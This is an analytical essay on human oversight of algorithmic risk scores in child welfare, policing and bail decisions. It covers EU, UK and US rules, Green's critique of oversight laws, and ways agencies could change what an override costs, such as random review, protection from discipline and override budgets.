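The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

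A caseworker with four minutes per case could argue that her agency had denied her this support, but the act sets no minimum time. It also doesn't stop a manager from penalizing her for overriding a score. Its whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the act, and an override doesn't count as a report.

These duties do not bind agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems, including those for law enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also lists systems for migration and access to essential services. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting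 up national supervision. For high-risk systems that public authorities already had, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* gives a deadline of 2 August 2030.

The amendment also weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

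According to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a public authority will have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, but the authority doesn't have to show that those people catch its mistakes.

### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what is meaningful.

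The act also lets organisations automate many more decisions if they tell people and let them object and get a human review. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive information, such as health data. An understaffed agency could therefore respond to the stricter definition by dropping the human check where other laws allow it. It would then review only the cases of people who complain, and many people won't know they can.

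An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The memorandum applies to federal bodies such as ICE, but state and local rules govern the hotline in Allegheny County and the courts in Kentucky. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a brief that names Kentucky, Maryland, Texas and Montana among the states developing their own requirements for human review. He worries that lawmakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

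| | Authority to disagree | Time to check | Protection after an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in regulators' guidance | Not mentioned | None |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Required, with competence and training | Not mentioned, but arguably part of "support" | None |
| UK act of 2025 | Implied by "meaningful" | Not mentioned | None |
| US federal memorandum | Implied by suitable oversight | Not mentioned | None |

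### Green's case against oversight laws

Green doubts that better drafting would make oversight laws work. Of the policies he surveyed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three kinds fail because people can't do what the policies expect of them.

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who trusted a system too much. London police officers checking matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining a score can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a contradiction when an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than staff do, then expects the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making their own predictions.

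Green adds that oversight laws shift responsibility from the people who chose a tool to the people who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. This is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and a law that names a human overseer makes it easier to create one.

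The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping for child welfare. Green himself mentions the Allegheny glitch as an exception, and the Colorado trial is another. An overseer doesn't have to predict better than the tool from the same data if she has information the tool lacks, such as what the caller has just alleged.

Green also attributes the failure of oversight mainly to limits on what people can notice. But several of the officials described earlier noticed what they took to be a mistake and let it stand because correcting it was slow or risky. Changing incentives could help in those cases, but it would help much less when a police officer looks at a false match and believes it is correct.

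His point about responsibility still holds despite these objections, because even a skilful overseer can take the blame for a tool that her agency should never have bought.

### Making agencies show that oversight works

A less pessimistic view is that oversight can work, but an agency should have to prove it. Green's proposal comes close to this view. Before using a tool, an agency would publish a written case that the tool is reliable and suits the decision. It would also have to show that staff can oversee the tool, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. The plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before launch.

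Some legal pressure to oversee these tools seems necessary. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies and found that well-established oversight of digital projects generally existed only where the law required it. Even then, most checks stopped once a project had approval. Staff with heavy workloads saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden.

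However, Green's experiments would miss much of the pressure that staff are under. A supervisor who overrides the tool freely in a laboratory may stop when she returns to an office that counts overrides. To find out, an agency has to test the tool with the real forms, deadlines and reviews. It also has to keep testing, because a test in the first week would probably make oversight look better than it is. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and they missed even obvious errors when the system later went wrong.

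Showing that oversight prevents harm requires many cases. If 3 percent of children come to harm under the old procedure and the agency hopes to cut this to 2 percent, it would need about 3,800 children in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small county could wait years for that many. Testing whether staff catch errors is much quicker. To tell a catch rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent, the agency needs about 300 deliberately wrong scores per group. It can put these in practice cases so that no real family is harmed.

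Proof of this kind would not answer all of Green's objections. If a tool is unjust even when it is accurate, as he believes police facial recognition is, good oversight only makes the tool harder to oppose.

### Changing what an override costs

An agency can change its own incentives without a new law. The table lists seven changes that follow from the pressures described so far. A change counts as tested if an agency made it for some staff or cases and compared their results with those of others.

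| Change | Pressure it addresses | Tested in the agencies described earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a random sample of agreements as well as overrides | Only disagreement attracts scrutiny | No |
| Requiring a reason for both | Only disagreement takes paperwork | No |
| Judging how an official decided, rather than the outcome | Fear of a visible error | No, only in laboratories |
| Answering staff objections | The sense that objecting is pointless | No |
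| Protecting reasoned overrides from discipline | Fear of punishment | No |
| Separating predictions from recommendations | A recommendation makes one choice safer | Partly, in Kentucky |
| Giving staff a fixed number of overrides | Uncertainty about how many are acceptable | No |

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a month, 100 of which override the tool, and its managers have time to review 100. If they review all the overrides, workers can avoid review by agreeing with the tool. If they pick 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random, each decision has a 10 percent chance of being reviewed, whether or not it follows the tool.

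The random review finds fewer mistakes. If 30 of the overrides and 45 of the agreements are wrong, reviewing every override finds 30 mistakes, while the random sample finds seven or eight on average. But managers who review only overrides will find none of the 45 wrong agreements. They could compromise and review 50 of each, which would catch about 15 wrong overrides and two or three wrong agreements. An override would still be nine times as likely as an agreement to be reviewed, so this would reduce the pressure but not remove it.

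Requiring a short reason for every decision can take less time than requiring a long one for each override. In the same office, a 30-second note on each of the 1,000 decisions takes about eight hours a month, while a ten-minute form for each of 100 overrides takes about 17. But staff may paste in the same phrase every time.

A more useful version would have the worker record a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which such prompts improved how people worked with algorithms. The agency would also have a record of what she would have done without the tool, which it usually lacks. Managers could then see how often the tool changes decisions, and in which cases. They could also see every time a worker changed her mind, so they would have to promise not to use that against her.

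### A tool for supervision meetings

Holding people accountable for how they make a decision has worked well in experiments, but a manager can easily reduce this to checking whether staff followed the tool. The 7ei tool at the Wisconsin child welfare contractor makes that difficult because it doesn't make a prediction for staff to follow. Instead, the team uses it to discuss seven subjects, such as what triggers the child's distress.

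According to Saxena and Guha, the agency built its supervision around these discussions, in which experienced colleagues join the caseworker and her supervisor. Only one person in the meeting is trained in the scoring rules and runs the tool, so that the others can think aloud. One supervisor said the talk often strayed and the tool brought it back. Saxena and Guha believe the meetings also reduce the risk that overworked staff will treat a tool as "a safe default" and let it take over their responsibility.

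The tool is simple, but the agency had to build a programme around it with three other parts. Child welfare staff received continuing training in how trauma affects children. They could consult a clinical supervisor and other specialists, including a national expert. The agency also set up the meetings.

Saxena and Guha don't give a price, but the staff time for meetings alone could be expensive. An agency that Saxena and colleagues studied in the same child welfare system served about 900 families. If six people met for an hour about each family twice a year, the meetings would take 10,800 working hours a year, or more than six full-time jobs. A hotline that makes 80 decisions a day could not hold such meetings for every report, although the Colorado teams managed a shorter discussion.

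The only evidence that 7ei improves decisions is what staff told the researchers, and there was no comparison group. Some said it had led to better outcomes in certain cases. Others said it made no difference when the district attorney's office cited a parent's past in opposing a child's return home. A program director said that good discussions depend on what caseworkers notice during home visits, and that the agency was mostly limited to hiring new graduates. The agency is also a private contractor, so even this example comes from outside the public sector.

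### Answering objections and protecting the people who make them

Some staff in Allegheny County doubted that anyone used their written reasons. If an official's objection leads the developers to fix a fault, it helps every later family the fault would have affected. That raises *V*, the value to the official of correcting a wrong recommendation in the earlier model. An agency could promise a reply within two weeks and publish how many objections had changed the tool. Under the US memorandum, agencies are to take account of feedback from the people who use a system, but those people aren't entitled to an answer.

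Protection from discipline would instead lower *k*, what an official loses by overriding. The agency would commit not to punish her for a bad outcome if she had recorded a reason that was sensible given the facts she had. In the earlier example from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty of 5 for mistaken overrides lowered a judge's cut-off, the highest risk at which she would release someone, from 20 to 10 percent. If a protection rule reduced the penalty to 1, the cut-off would rise to 16.7 percent.

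US aviation offers a partial precedent. Pilots who promptly report their own rule violations to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. A rule for caseworkers would need similar exceptions, and someone outside the caseworker's chain of command should decide whether her reason was good enough.

The agency should give the same protection to a screener who agrees with the tool and explains why. If it protects only overrides, a worried screener gains by disagreeing with the tool even when she doesn't think it is wrong. The agency can't stop a newspaper from criticizing her, or a prosecutor from charging her as prosecutors charged the social workers in Los Angeles. For the same reason, such a rule would give almost no protection to a bail judge who fears voters.

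### Showing a prediction without a recommendation

If officials feel safer following a recommendation, an agency can remove it from the screen and show only the score. The Colorado teams saw only a score from the start. Kentucky did the opposite, adding a recommendation to an existing risk level, but none of the agencies described earlier has removed a recommendation and left everything else the same.

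If an agency removes a recommendation, staff may start to disregard the score, as they may have done in the western county that attached no rule to it. Some recommendations are also worth keeping because they counteract officials' existing fears. A bail judge who worries about releasing anyone may have a much greater need for a recommendation to release than a hotline supervisor has for one to investigate.

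A smaller change would be for the label to state whose recommendation it is. Replacing "High-risk protocol", which sounds like a finding about the family, with "County policy is to investigate at this score" would remind a supervisor that people chose the threshold and that she may know something they didn't. The new label might also make her more likely to follow the recommendation, because disagreeing with the county may feel riskier than disagreeing with software. An agency could test this by showing each label in alternate weeks.

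### A fixed number of overrides

The juvenile detention centres described earlier tell staff roughly what share of cases they may override. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how an official should use a fixed allowance of overrides. In their model, a caseworker has one housing place to give in each period, and two households want it. The default gives it to the worse-off household. The caseworker can see how much each household would gain and can override the default if the other household would gain more, but she has only *K* overrides for *T* periods.

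Her best strategy is to override whenever the extra gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. With τ periods left and *k* overrides in hand, this threshold is

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

where *V* is now the total benefit that she can expect from that point on.

The simplest case has two periods and one override. Suppose the default has a 50% chance of being right in each period. When it is wrong, an override brings one of two equally likely gains. The table compares two hypothetical offices.

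| | Office with similar cases | Office with very unequal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains from an override | 5 or 7 | 2 or 10 |
| Expected gain from keeping it for the second period | 3 | 3 |
| Gains worth taking in the first period | 5 and 7 | Only 10 |
| Chance that she uses it in the first period | 50% | 25% |

If all the gains were 100 times larger, the threshold would rise in proportion and a sensible official would override in the same cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and for a broad family of distributions. The official waits longer to use her overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and uses them earlier when the cases are much alike.

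The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and gave people more stability. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, and the paper reports no formal limit on exceptions. The researchers inferred the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household and counted any placement that departed from it as an override.

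Caseworkers overrode the rule in different ways when space opened up in transitional housing. When 4.4 more households than average (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19 percent lower odds of sending a household to a shelter when the rule pointed to transitional housing. The odds of the opposite override were about 10 percent higher, though the evidence is weak. The odds of any override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November, December or June.

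Pokharel and colleagues use the link with vacancies to check that the data are consistent with their model, and acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain the Monday pattern. They argue that the link reflects more than the number of free places, because they compared households with the same inferred recommendation. But they inferred that recommendation from facts about the household, not from vacancies, so some of the "overrides" may be cases in which a caseworker wanted to follow her usual rule but found the housing full.

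The St. Louis data don't test a limit on overrides, and the model doesn't support one. The model's caseworker always knows which household would gain more, so she does best with no limit. A limit improves decisions only if most of the overrides it prevents would have been wrong.

As in the earlier example of a monthly limit, identical cases can also come out differently, even if the caseworker uses her budget perfectly. In the office with unequal cases, she doesn't use her override for a gain of 2 in the first period, but she does in the second if she still has it. If a household that lost the place in the first period asked why, the answer would have to be that she was saving her override for someone else.
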